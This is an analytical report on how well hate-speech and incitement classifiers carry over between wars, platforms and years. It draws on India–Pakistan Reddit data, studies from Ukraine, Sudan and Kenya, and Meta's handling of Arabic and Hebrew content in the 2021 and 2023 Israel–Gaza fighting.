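Transfer between the languages of two warring sides also has a problem that peacetime tests can't reveal. In Arlandic comments, hostile posts are about Tessians and proud ones are about Arlanders, so a classifier trained on them may learn to treat the word "Tessian" as a sign of hostility. In Tessian comments the roles are reversed, so the classifier could flag "God protect the Tessian people" and pass "Arlanders deserve what is coming", even if it interpreted every word correctly. A team could test for this by swapping the two names in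 its test comments and checking whether the scores change. Replacing both names with a neutral word such as "group" before training might reduce the problem, but it would also remove information the classifier needs to distinguish threats against the enemy from criticism of the writer's own side.

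## Does a classifier trained on one crisis or platform work on the next?

Nobody seems to have trained an incitement classifier on one armed conflict and tested it on another under the same labelling rules. The nearest evidence comes from general hate-speech data and from wartime studies of related categories. In most of this evidence, classifiers perform much worse on a new collection of posts, but the cause is rarely clear, and a team would need to know it before reusing an old classifier.

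### What changes from one crisis to the next

A classifier trained on comments from 2019 would have no examples of "sindoor" used to refer to military strikes. Sindoor is the red powder that many married Hindu women wear in the parting of their hair. In May 2025 India used the word to name its strikes on Pakistan, about two weeks after gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Kashmir. After that, "They need more sindoor" could be a call for missile strikes rather than a remark about the powder.

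Opposing sides also use different names for the same events and places. Pakistan called its reply to those strikes Operation Bunyan Marsoos, and its press writes "IIOJK" for Indian-administered Kashmir. A team that collects training comments by searching for "Operation Sindoor" will probably get mostly Indian comments.

The targets of hostility can change within a single war. *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (Gerard, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) studied Telegram posts by Russian and Ukrainian war bloggers. Posts that portrayed an outside group as a threat or as evil increased mostly after announcements of American military aid among Russian bloggers, and mostly after battlefield gains and losses among Ukrainian bloggers. A classifier trained on Russian posts that attack Ukrainians might miss later ones that attack "the West".

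The commenters may also differ. In the 2019 crisis, many of the people who called for peace joined the discussion only when war looked likely. If more Tessians than Arlanders comment in the next crisis, "we" and "they" will refer to different countries than before in most comments.

The Sudanese and Kenyan peacebuilders who worked with Cheboi and colleagues reported that people alter coded terms to get past moderation. The researchers warn that a classifier trained today may be out of date within months.

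### What changes from one platform to another

More than half of the YouTube comments that Palakodety and colleagues sampled from the 2019 India–Pakistan crisis were in romanised Hindi. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, by Khare, Shin and Singhal, reports that only 3.5% of Reddit comments about six crises between the two countries contained any Hindi or Urdu. A classifier trained on the Reddit comments could not process much of the YouTube discussion, even though both concern the same conflict.

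Posts also differ in length and in how much they depend on context. A blogger broadcasting to followers on a Telegram channel may write several paragraphs that make sense alone. A Reddit reply often makes sense only within its thread, and a comment under a video may be a two-word slogan. Researchers often widen these differences when they clean their data. Khare and colleagues dropped 26,268 comments of fewer than three words and acknowledge that this removed some short slogans. A classifier trained on the remaining comments would have few examples of the slogans that fill a live chat.

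Moderation limits which comments researchers can collect. About 20% of the comments in the Reddit collection had lost their text, mostly because moderators or Reddit had removed it. The share was 27.3% in r/pakistan, a large forum for Pakistan, and 16.6% in six India-focused forums. The share was also twice as high in 2025 as in 2019. The comments most useful for training an incitement classifier are probably overrepresented among the missing ones, so the surviving comments from 2019 and 2025 aren't equally good samples of what people wrote.

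Where moderators remove slurs, users who want to attack a group have to use other words. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites findings that models that rely too heavily on particular slurs may miss hate worded differently on a new platform. It also cites evidence that language models identify explicit hate well but tend to group implicit hate with harmless posts. A classifier trained on an unmoderated Telegram channel could therefore do badly on a strictly moderated site.

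The audience affects what people write even within one platform. Khare and colleagues followed 1,560 Reddit users who commented both inside and outside their usual group of forums. The rate at which these users opposed the other side was 0.342 inside the group and 0.380 outside it. Some platforms also carry far more pictures than others, and a text classifier can't read pictures.

A team can measure some of these differences before anyone labels a comment. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) uses two measures. Jaccard overlap is the number of words that appear on both platforms divided by the number that appear on either. For the proxy A-distance, a program learns to guess which platform a comment came from, and its error rate e gives the distance:

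distance = 2 × (1 − 2e)

If the program does no better than chance, e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it always guesses correctly, the distance is 2. In the Chinese study, the platform furthest from the training data was Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app not included in that data. Such measures can show that a team's comments differ from the training data, but they can't detect when a familiar word has taken on a new meaning.

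### What a sound test would look like

Suppose that Arland and Tessia fought in 2019 and again in 2025. To find out whether a classifier from the first war works in the second, a team would need to:

1. Collect comments from both wars on the same platform, using each side's names for the main events.
2. Have the same annotators label both sets with one codebook. They should see the date and the video, and they should get the two sets mixed together, so that they don't become stricter between one war and the next.
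3. Train a classifier on the 2019 comments and choose its threshold using only those.
4. Test it on a random sample of the 2025 comments.
5. Train a second classifier on an equal number of 2025 comments and test it on the same sample.

The last step is easy to leave out. If the old classifier has an F1 of 0.80 on unseen comments from 2019 and 0.60 on comments from 2025, and the new classifier reaches only 0.70 on the 2025 comments, then the change of war accounts for only 10 of the 20 points lost. The other 10 are lost because the 2025 comments are harder for any classifier. The team should also report AUC, which doesn't depend on how common incitement is.

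Testing for platform shift takes the same steps, but with one war and two platforms. A single pair of wars would reveal little about how well classifiers transfer in general, because two air campaigns between the same countries are a far easier test than, for example, training on Kashmir and testing on Sudan.

### Why ordinary cross-dataset tests can't separate the causes

Researchers more often train a classifier on one published hate-speech dataset and test it on another. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, did this with three English datasets, which gave six combinations of training and test data. Two, Davidson and HatEval, contain only tweets, and the third, HateXplain, mixes posts from Twitter and Gab, a platform popular with American conservatives. Their BERT classifier had a mean AUC of 0.672 on a new dataset, where guessing would give 0.5. After further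 training on 2,000 labelled posts from the new dataset, the mean was 0.891.

A change of platform can't explain much of the large 0.22 gap. When BERT was trained on one of the two tweet-only datasets, HatEval and Davidson, and tested on the other, its AUC was about 0.70 in both directions, not much better than the average of 0.66 for the other four combinations. The two datasets differ in their targets, in how the researchers found the tweets, and in what counts as hate. HatEval covers hatred of women and immigrants. Davidson has a separate category for offensive tweets, but Shubeli and colleagues counted such a tweet as hate if at least one annotator had called it hateful. These tweets make up 70% of Davidson's hate class, so a classifier trained on it learns mostly to flag rudeness. If HatEval's annotators would have called the same tweets harmless, no classifier could satisfy both sets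 of rules.

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) presents a similar result as evidence that hateful language changes. Models from the Davidson project were 90% accurate on their original data and 76% accurate on a newer dataset. New slang may explain part of that drop, but a new dataset usually also has different annotators, a different definition of hate speech and a different proportion of hateful posts, which also affects accuracy.

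*xList-Hate* (2026) cites work that attributes poor transfer to differing label definitions and to shortcuts, which are words that happen to go with a label in one dataset. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) surveys the reasons that models struggle to generalise. Shahi and Majchrzak recommend adding old datasets to new training data when their definitions and content are similar. This advice is more relevant now that researchers can no longer collect Facebook and Twitter posts through free tools, because a team building a YouTube classifier may have only old Twitter data to train on.

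A much smaller change can also badly hurt a classifier's performance. HatEval, a dataset built for a competition, has official training and test sets in which tweets with certain hashtags and terms are hateful at different rates. Shubeli and colleagues took BERT classifiers first trained on Davidson or HateXplain and updated them with labelled tweets from HatEval's training set. On other tweets from that set, both had an AUC of 0.87. On the official test set, the Davidson classifier's AUC was 0.66 and the HateXplain classifier's was 0.68. LLaMA-3-8B, which was given only instructions, went from 0.80 to 0.76. The updated classifiers had probably learned which hashtags went with hate in the training set. A team that collects wartime comments by searching for a few slogans could train a classifier with the same flaw, and wouldn't notice if it tested only on comments from that search.

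### Six India–Pakistan crises on Reddit

Khare and colleagues' study is the best evidence on whether crises between the same two countries resemble each other. They collected 305,217 comments on submissions posted to ten Reddit forums from 2019 to 2025. The study covers six crises, four of them military: the Pulwama attack and the Balakot strike in 2019, and the Pahalgam attack and Operation Sindoor in 2025. The other two were India's decision in August 2019 to revoke Article 370, which had given Kashmir a special constitutional status, and the ceasefire agreement of February 2021.

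GPT-5.2 labelled each comment with a sentiment and one of six frames, meaning the explanation of the conflict that the comment advances, such as security, politics or civilian suffering. Six frames and three sentiments make 18 combinations, and the share of comments in each combination gives a crisis a signature of 18 numbers. The researchers compared signatures by cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

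Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching shares, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared shares. For example, with only two categories, a crisis with 80% security comments and 20% political ones has a distance of 0.01 from a crisis with a 70–30 split and 0.53 from one with a 20–80 split.

The distance between Pulwama and Operation Sindoor, six years apart, was 0.0074, so the two mixes were nearly identical. Between Pulwama and the Article 370 dispute, only six months apart, it was 0.2058. All six pairs of military crises were closer to each other than any military crisis was to Article 370. The ceasefire, a diplomatic agreement, was an exception to the pattern. It was only 0.0377 from Article 370, a constitutional change, which is closer than some military crises were to each other. The study includes only one diplomatic agreement and one constitutional change, so it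 can't show whether other crises of those types would look similar.

This makes transfer between similar crises plausible. If people respond to an air strike in 2025 with about the same mix of military pride, anger and grief as in 2019, the new comments will at least resemble those used to train a 2019 classifier. The type of crisis might then matter more than the age of the training data, and a team preparing for another exchange of strikes would do better to train on comments from the last exchange than on comments from a more recent constitutional dispute.

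But the signature doesn't test transfer. None of its categories is incitement, so calls for violence could have doubled without changing it. It also doesn't measure wording, and a classifier has to recognise "Sindoor" as well as the general idea of a military strike. About 60% of the comments posted during the crises came from India-focused forums and 12% from r/pakistan, so the signature mostly describes one side of the argument.

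Comments within one frame can also be very different. During Operation Sindoor, many religious comments in the Indian forums attacked the other side's faith, while more of those in r/pakistan were devotional. GPT-5.2 labelled 22% of the religious comments in r/pakistan positive, against 8% in the Indian forums. One comment credited Pakistan's missile strikes to God's help, which could count as celebrating violence even though its sentiment is positive.

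The study also tested whether toxicity, which many moderation systems score, predicts which comments divide a forum. Reddit flags a comment as controversial when it gets many votes both for and against. Reddit flagged 7.6% of the comments that contained offensive language and 6.8% of the rest. The rate differed far more between forums, at 11.7% in the general-audience ones and 4.7% in the Indian ones. A toxicity score is therefore a poor guide to what people will argue about, but this result doesn't measure how well it finds incitement. Nearly everyone in an angry forum might vote for "bomb Lahore", and Reddit wouldn't flag it as controversial.

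The collection is well suited to testing transfer because it covers several crises on one platform. Someone would need to label a few thousand comments from 2019 and 2025 for incitement, using the same codebook for both years.

### Evidence from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan

Miner and Ortega (2024), in *An NLP Case Study on Predicting the Before and After*, trained models on posts from before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and used them to predict how toxic posts would be once each war began. They report an error of nearly 1.2%, which is a mean squared error of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical prediction was off by about 0.11. Most posts scored around 0.2 or lower, and the models tended to underestimate the most toxic ones, which matter most to a moderator.

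We would learn little about incitement even from perfect predictions, because no person labelled the posts. Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, scored short phrases, and each post's score was the average for the phrases in it. A model given the phrase counts can largely recompute that average. The Gaza training data are tweets from late 2022, with "fifa worldcup" among the most common phrases, while the test data are Reddit posts from October 2023, with an automatic bot message among the most common. Average toxicity rose, but the platform and the year had changed as well as the war, so the rise can't be attributed to the war alone. Miner and Ortega left tests between the two wars for future work.

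Gerard and colleagues used human labels for othering, which means presenting another group as fundamentally different and threatening. They divided it into four categories: threats to culture, threats to survival, vilification and dehumanisation. Only some othering is incitement. For example, a complaint that Ukrainian schools are erasing the Russian language counts as othering but doesn't call for an attack.

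People labelled a small set of posts from each source, and the researchers tested their models against the majority labels:

| Source | Posts labelled by people | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian war bloggers, Telegram | 316, with six annotators | 0.62 to 0.73 |
| Ukrainian war bloggers, Telegram | 212, with two annotators | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Gab, in English | 329 | 0.87 to 0.92 |

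GPT-4o then labelled 20,000 more Telegram posts for about $70, and the team trained LLaMA-3-8B on those labels. On the human-labelled posts, the F1 for each category was between 0.80 and 0.89 in both Russian and Ukrainian. These are good scores, but some categories are small. For example, only 32 of the Ukrainian posts contained dehumanisation. The team had also searched for terms such as "Ukronazis" to find enough examples, so the scores don't predict accuracy on ordinary posts.

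A model trained on the Russian posts had an F1 of 0.53 on Gab. The F1 rose to 0.76 with a system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before each text) that described the new setting and related the new posts to the training posts. Adjusting the threshold for each category raised the F1 to 0.77. Most of the gain came from finding more othering, as recall rose from 0.56 to 0.71.

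This is encouraging, because writing a prompt takes hours rather than weeks. However, the platform, language and subject all changed at once, and Gab's users weren't at war. The study has no score for a model trained on Gab posts, so it's unclear how much of the loss remains after the new prompt. The researchers also tested models trained on one side's posts on the other side's, which the cross-lingual hate speech studies didn't do for Russian and Ukrainian. In their summary, the F1 score on Ukrainian posts rises from 0.66 before adaptation to 0.76 after, but they don't specify which training data produced these scores.

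Cheboi and colleagues' results from Sudan are closer to what a monitoring team would face. In a random sample of posts from the war, the better of two general Arabic hate-speech models found 26% of the hateful posts, and 29% of the posts it flagged were hateful. The model trained on Sudanese posts found 39%, and 42% of the posts it flagged were hateful. The word list that the peacebuilders had used until then found 10%. The general models used their own definitions of hate, so the gap between them and the local model reflects both the change of conflict and the difference in definitions.

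In Kenya, a model trained elsewhere found 21 of the 64 polarising posts in the test set. The local model found ten but raised fewer false alarms. The local team had only 70 positive examples to train on. A classifier trained elsewhere can therefore be the better choice until a team has labelled enough posts of its own.

### Does a classifier get worse with age?

*HALTT* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. *ParsHate* (2026) reports a similar drop on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. A model trained on a separate collection of Persian tweets had a macro-F1 above 88% on the tweets from 2020 to 2022, but in the mid-50s to mid-60s on those from 2013 to 2015. Because the platform and language were the same, they can't explain the fall of more than 20 points.

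The test applies a classifier to tweets older than its training data, while a platform would apply it to newer posts. The test also lacks a good comparison for the early years. Models trained on a single year's tweets did worse overall, probably because each year has few examples, so we can't tell whether the tweets from 2013 to 2015 are just harder to classify.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 on hateful posts that fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts stayed at about 0.74. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older meanings of words such as "gammon", which means a kind of ham but became a political insult in Britain.

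Most of that decline, though, seems to come from a change in prevalence. One of the weaker models, FLAN-T5-small, never recognised a hateful post, so it presumably labelled everything harmless. The F1 on harmless posts for such a model depends only on p, the share of posts that are harmless:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022. Combining these shares with GPT-4o's two F1 scores gives a recall of 81% in both years and a false-positive rate that rose from 31% to 36%. The fall in prevalence alone would have cut GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts from 0.76 to 0.63. Only the remaining drop of about three points reflects the model getting worse at the task or the posts getting harder.

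A second experiment in *Hatevolution* avoids this problem. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one had a recently coined term in place of a word with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. A new word can therefore change a model's decision even when the meaning stays the same. Wartime slang may be harder still, because its meaning often isn't written down anywhere.

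The table shows what changed in each of the main tests. Only the Russian-to-Gab test kept the labelling rules fixed, and it changed everything else.

| Test | Event or topic | Platform | Labelling rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between three hate-speech datasets (Shubeli and colleagues) | Changed | The same in two of six combinations | Changed | AUC 0.67, against 0.89 after 2,000 new labels |
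| Russian war bloggers to Gab (Gerard and colleagues) | Changed | Changed | The same | F1 0.53, then 0.77 after adaptation |
| General Arabic models to the war in Sudan (Cheboi and colleagues) | Changed | Unclear | Changed | Recall 26%, against 39% for a local model |
| Recent Persian tweets to older ones (*ParsHate*) | Changed | The same | Changed, but constant across the test years | Macro-F1 above 88%, then mid-50s to mid-60s |

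### Updating a classifier in a new crisis

A team can update an existing classifier for a new crisis instead of building another. The easiest update is to change the instructions given to a large language model. Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Their system, HateGuard, prompts a language model to reason step by step about whether a tweet is hateful. When a new wave of hate begins, the system adds the new targets and insults to the prompt without changing the model. HateGuard was between 10.59% and 88% more accurate than the methods the researchers compared it with.

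Only 237 of the tweets about Ukraine are hateful, and the annotators lived in the United States and Canada. The search terms included a hashtag insulting Putin, so the sample may contain more hostility towards Russians than towards Ukrainians. Still, one codebook covers all three events, and about 40% to 45% of the labelled tweets in each are hateful. Training a classifier on the pandemic and Capitol tweets and testing it on the Ukraine tweets would be a fair test of transfer from peacetime hate to a war.

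Updating the model itself takes some labelled posts. Shubeli and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B label posts from the new dataset, trained BERT on LLaMA's most confident labels, and then added human labels. With 200 human labels, this method had a mean AUC of 0.865, against 0.765 for BERT trained on human labels alone. With 2,000, the scores were nearly equal (0.899 against 0.891). The combined method needed between 200 and 800 human labels to beat the best option that used no human labels.

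The human labels helped partly by correcting LLaMA. On HateXplain, 35% of its confident labels were wrong, and almost all of those were false alarms. When people labeled the posts LLaMA was least confident about in that dataset, BERT needed 800 human labels to beat the best method that used none. With randomly chosen posts, it needed 1,200 or 1,600. LLaMA-3-8B dates from 2024, and a current model might make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still need to be given the team's definition of hate.

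At the rate Verma and colleagues paid, 800 labels would cost about $600. But 41% to 53% of the posts in Shubeli's test sets were hateful, so 200 labels would cover roughly 80 to 100 hateful posts. If only 2% of wartime comments incite hostility, a team would have to read at least 4,000 random comments to find that many. Cheboi and colleagues' random samples are a more realistic guide to how common such posts are. In Sudan, 349 of 4,101 posts were hateful (8.5%), and in Kenya, 70 of 5,653 were polarising (1.2%).

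A team could prepare some training data before a war. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes detectors trained entirely on hate speech that language models generated in the voices of invented people. The best detector had an F1 above 70% on three of four existing datasets. But comments generated before a war can't include slang coined later.

Word lists are also quick to update. Ali and colleagues started from 749 hateful words and used word embeddings to find others used in similar ways, including deliberate misspellings. People then checked the candidates and rejected 36% of them. Before starting, the researchers had to clean the published lists, because one of them, Hatebase, includes "India" as a slur. If they had left it in, the program would have found other country names, and the list would have flagged nearly every news report in an India–Pakistan crisis.

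All of these methods depend on somebody noticing that the language has changed. A team that labels only the comments its classifier flags won't find new euphemisms that the classifier doesn't flag. Having people who follow the conflict label a small random sample every week would catch more of them, but if 2% of comments incite hostility, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten that do.

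## What happened when platforms used such classifiers in wartime?

Meta's moderation of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict is the best-documented example. A consultancy examined internal data, journalists obtained internal documents, and campaigners collected complaints from users. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, ruled on individual posts. None of them published accuracy figures for the classifiers, and much of the evidence concerns other rules, such as Meta's ban on praising groups it lists as dangerous. Together, though, they give a good picture of the errors and whom they harmed.

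Meta's hostile speech classifier looks for hate speech as well as calls for violence, so it covers more than incitement.

### May 2021: a classifier for Arabic and none for Hebrew

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a war between Israel and Hamas. On peak days Meta had up to ten times its usual number of posts to review, and too few reviewers who read Arabic or Hebrew. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one for Hebrew.

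The Oversight Board asked for an independent review, and Meta hired the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which reported in September 2022. BSR interviewed staff and users, read cases and examined Meta's data. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic before anyone reported them. BSR attributes this difference largely to the Arabic classifier and to rules that Meta bases on US terrorism law.

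In Hebrew, the more common error was leaving up posts that broke the rules, mainly because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. Both errors occurred on both sides, though. Meta wrongly removed some Israeli users' posts, and left up some incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the classifier learned from the decisions of human reviewers, many of whom may not have understood it. A reviewer who mistakes a Palestinian idiom for a threat creates a wrong training label, and the classifier can repeat the mistake on thousands of posts. Reviewers of Hebrew posts were much more likely to know the language and the local context, because most Hebrew speakers live in Israel.

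BSR found no sign that Meta or its employees had set out to harm any group. It did find unintentional bias, meaning policies that look neutral but affect people differently. For example, Hamas governs Gaza and is on the US list of terrorist organisations, so Palestinians who discussed their own government were more likely to break Meta's rules. Penalties under those rules were also heavier.

A simple word list caused one of the worst errors. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigades, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to post about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

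BSR acknowledges that nobody knew what share of Arabic or Hebrew posts in the region broke the rules. Arabic speakers had more posts wrongly removed per user, but they may also have posted more about the fighting, so the figure doesn't show that a harmless Arabic post was more likely to be removed than a harmless Hebrew one. Meta could have answered that question by having people label random samples of posts in both languages. BSR also published none of the underlying numbers, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

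### The Hebrew classifier

In its reply, Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew classifier. It added that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages, because training them takes large amounts of data. A year later, Meta (2023) marked the recommendation to build working Hebrew classifiers as complete. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh welcomed the classifier and asked Meta to publish data on how accurately it detected hate speech.

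Hamas attacked Israel a few weeks later, on 7 October 2023. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell of the Wall Street Journal reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) that Meta's tools had performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, adds that Meta admitted internally that it hadn't used the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data.

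Meta later told a United Nations working group that it had classifiers for both Arabic and Hebrew, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*. Both accounts can be true, since a company can run a classifier on posts but not on comments, which are shorter and may need their own labels. But calling the tool "complete" was misleading, because it didn't cover comments, one of the main places where people were arguing about the war.

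It's hard to tell how much Hebrew incitement Meta missed as a result. 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update* (2023) reported that the group's own detection tool had found over 103,000 cases of hate speech or incitement among 120,000 Hebrew posts from 7 to 18 October. That is 86%, about ten times the share of hateful posts in the random samples from Sudan's war. The group must either have searched for hostile posts or used a tool that flags far too much, so the figure can't be used to estimate prevalence. Still, the number of cases is large enough to suggest that a Hebrew classifier would have had plenty to find.

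### How far did Meta lower its thresholds?

According to the Journal, Meta normally hid a comment only when its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. After 7 October, hateful comments from the region surged and Meta cut the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East. *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Ynetnews' summary of the Journal's report, describes a five- to tenfold increase in such comments. Hostile comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta cut the threshold to 25% there alone.

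The Oversight Board wrote in its December 2023 decision *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* that Meta had lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language, and Meta had not reversed it by 11 December.

The percentages are less certain. The Board gave none, and it didn't mention a separate setting for Palestinians. A letter to Meta from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office repeats the figures and credits the Journal, and Ynetnews and Shtaya give the same numbers, so these accounts add no independent evidence. But according to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. Meta is unlikely to have defended a setting that didn't exist, so the figures are probably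 right.

Warren asked Meta how many posts it had restricted in each language. According to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024), Meta's six-page reply gave a single total of more than 2.2 million pieces of Hebrew and Arabic content removed or marked as disturbing in the nine days after 7 October. The total doesn't separate the two languages, or deletions from warning labels, so we can't tell from it whether Meta treated the two sides equally.

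### What a lower threshold trades away

If a system's scores are accurate probabilities, its threshold implies how bad the operator thinks a miss is compared with a false alarm. Hiding a comment with probability p of inciting violence is worthwhile when

p × cost of missing incitement > (1 − p) × cost of hiding a harmless comment

The two sides are equal at the threshold t, so

cost of missing incitement / cost of hiding a harmless comment = (1 − t) / t

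An 80% threshold treats wrongly hiding a comment as four times as bad as missing an inciting one. At 40%, a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongly hidden comment, and at 25% it is three times as bad. Meta may never have made this calculation, but lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% has the same effect as deciding that missed incitement matters twelve times as much as before, relative to wrongly hidden comments.

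The next table shows the effect on a million comments, 50,000 of which incite violence. The numbers are invented but consistent with a system whose scores are accurate.

| Threshold | Inciting comments hidden | Inciting comments missed | Harmless comments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 32,500 | 17,500 | 11,000 |
| 25% | 37,500 | 12,500 | 21,500 |

The first cut to the classifier's threshold catches 12,500 more inciting comments and hides 9,000 more harmless ones. Many people would accept that trade-off during a massacre. The second cut catches only 5,000 more inciting comments and hides another 10,500 harmless ones, so it hides more harmless comments for each inciting one it catches.

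Real scores are rarely this accurate, as Verma and colleagues found with their rough first model. A classifier that handles Palestinian Arabic poorly will give some real threats low scores and some harmless remarks high ones. Lowering the threshold then catches some of the missed threats, but hides more harmless comments than the table shows.

Meta's explanation for the 25% threshold has some merit. If violent comments are more common in one place, a uniform threshold will leave more of them visible there, and people living there may be in more danger. But with the lower threshold, Instagram would hide a comment with a score of 30% if its author was in Ramallah, because of what other people there wrote, and show it if the author was in Tel Aviv. Meta employees objected, and one wrote in an internal forum that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

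Shtaya reports that Meta had switched off its Hebrew classifier for Instagram comments. If so, the lower 40% threshold would have affected Hebrew comments only through Meta's other tools, some of which work in any language. Palestinians may therefore have faced both a stricter threshold on their own comments and weaker detection of Hebrew comments that threatened them.

### Who loses when Meta hides a harmless comment?

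Wrongful restrictions first harm the people whose posts are restricted. In October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked the public in English, Arabic and Hebrew for examples of such restrictions, from any point of view. It reviewed 1,285 reports and accepted 1,050, nearly all from Instagram and Facebook. Of those, all but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians.

One user noticed that Instagram was deleting comments as spam a few hours after posting. By the next day it deleted them almost instantly. The user then couldn't "like" news posts about Palestine, and finally couldn't answer comments on their own posts. In more than 300 cases, people showed that they couldn't appeal. Some stopped commenting, and others used misspellings and symbols to get past the filters, which makes it harder for a classifier to learn what peaceful comments look like.

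These cases show real harm, but we can learn little from them about the hostile speech classifier. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that they don't reflect the overall distribution of removals. Most were in English and they came from more than 60 countries, so the Arabic classifier and the regional thresholds probably explain only a minority. Meta cited its rule against spam most often.

The organisation found fewer removals under the rules on hate speech, bullying and incitement, but these removals look like the mistakes classifiers made in research. For example, Facebook cited its bullying rule when it removed a post asking how anyone could justify killing babies and innocent civilians. Instagram applied its incitement rule to a picture of a dead child in a Gaza hospital with a caption blaming Israel for the bombing. Both posts condemn violence, but they use words that also appear in posts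 that don't.

Flag emojis are harder to judge because, like the phrase "free Palestine", they can express sympathy or celebrate a killing, depending on the post above them. In The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023), Meta acknowledged hiding some comments with the Palestinian flag emoji in "offensive" contexts. A spokesperson cited the rules against praising Hamas and celebrating anyone's death.

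Such removals also keep information from readers. *Al-Shifa Hospital*, another Oversight Board decision from December 2023, concerned an Instagram video that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta had also lowered the threshold of its classifier for graphic content, which removed the video. Meta then rejected the user's appeal automatically because its classifiers were highly confident that the video broke the rules, so the appeal did not provide an independent check on the classifiers. Meta restored the video only after the Board had chosen the case.

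Israelis and their supporters lost posts as well. In the *Hostages* case, a Facebook user shared a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, and asked people to watch it to understand the attack. Meta's systems removed the video because its rules banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack, even when the person sharing it condemned the attack. Meta began to allow such videos around 20 October, but only from accounts that get extra human review, and extended the exception to everyone on 16 November. Families who wanted attention for their missing relatives had to wait more than a month. Both cases concern videos and rules other than incitement, but the loss to the person who posted is similar.

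A platform can make wrong removals less harmful by not penalizing the accounts involved. After the October attack, Meta still removed copies of videos already in its database of banned material, but it stopped adding strikes, which lead to account restrictions. In May 2021, false strikes had stayed on the accounts of people who didn't appeal. The Board agreed that withholding strikes helps but considered it insufficient, because the removals still prevent people from sharing evidence of possible war crimes.

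### Who loses when Meta misses incitement?

A hostile comment that stays online harms the people it targets, even though many of them may never see it. Users sent Human Rights Watch examples of such comments, including "Make Gaza a parking lot" and one whose writer hoped that Israel would wipe Palestine "off the face of the earth". Users had reported both, and Instagram answered that neither broke its guidelines.

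A lower threshold might not have removed either comment. Both attack a place or a country without naming an ethnic or religious group, and Verma and colleagues' codebook also left out such comments. If a platform's rules allow a comment, or its reviewers think so, a more sensitive classifier only sends it to review sooner.

Platforms could not run these classifiers on incitement sent in encrypted messages. People BSR interviewed described right-wing Israelis using WhatsApp in May 2021 to organise attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis and on journalists. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, and Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram posts doesn't apply there.

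Missed incitement is also harder to count than wrongful removals. Someone whose post is removed can appeal, and a successful appeal adds to the record of wrongful removals. A violent comment that stays up is recorded as a miss only if somebody reports it and a reviewer judges it correctly. BSR noted that Meta had no specific measure of how much it missed. Public pressure over removals is therefore better documented than pressure over misses, even if misses do more damage.

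In May 2021, Palestinians had more of their own posts wrongly removed than Israelis did, and Hebrew posts threatening Palestinians were less likely to be taken down than posts threatening Israelis. Some incitement against Israelis also stayed up. A single accuracy figure for all languages would be of little use because a company could improve it by tuning the Arabic classifier without narrowing the gap between the two groups.

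### Did Meta fix the problems?

In its final update, published in December, Meta (2025) says it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations and is still working on one. It plans no further action on the other four.

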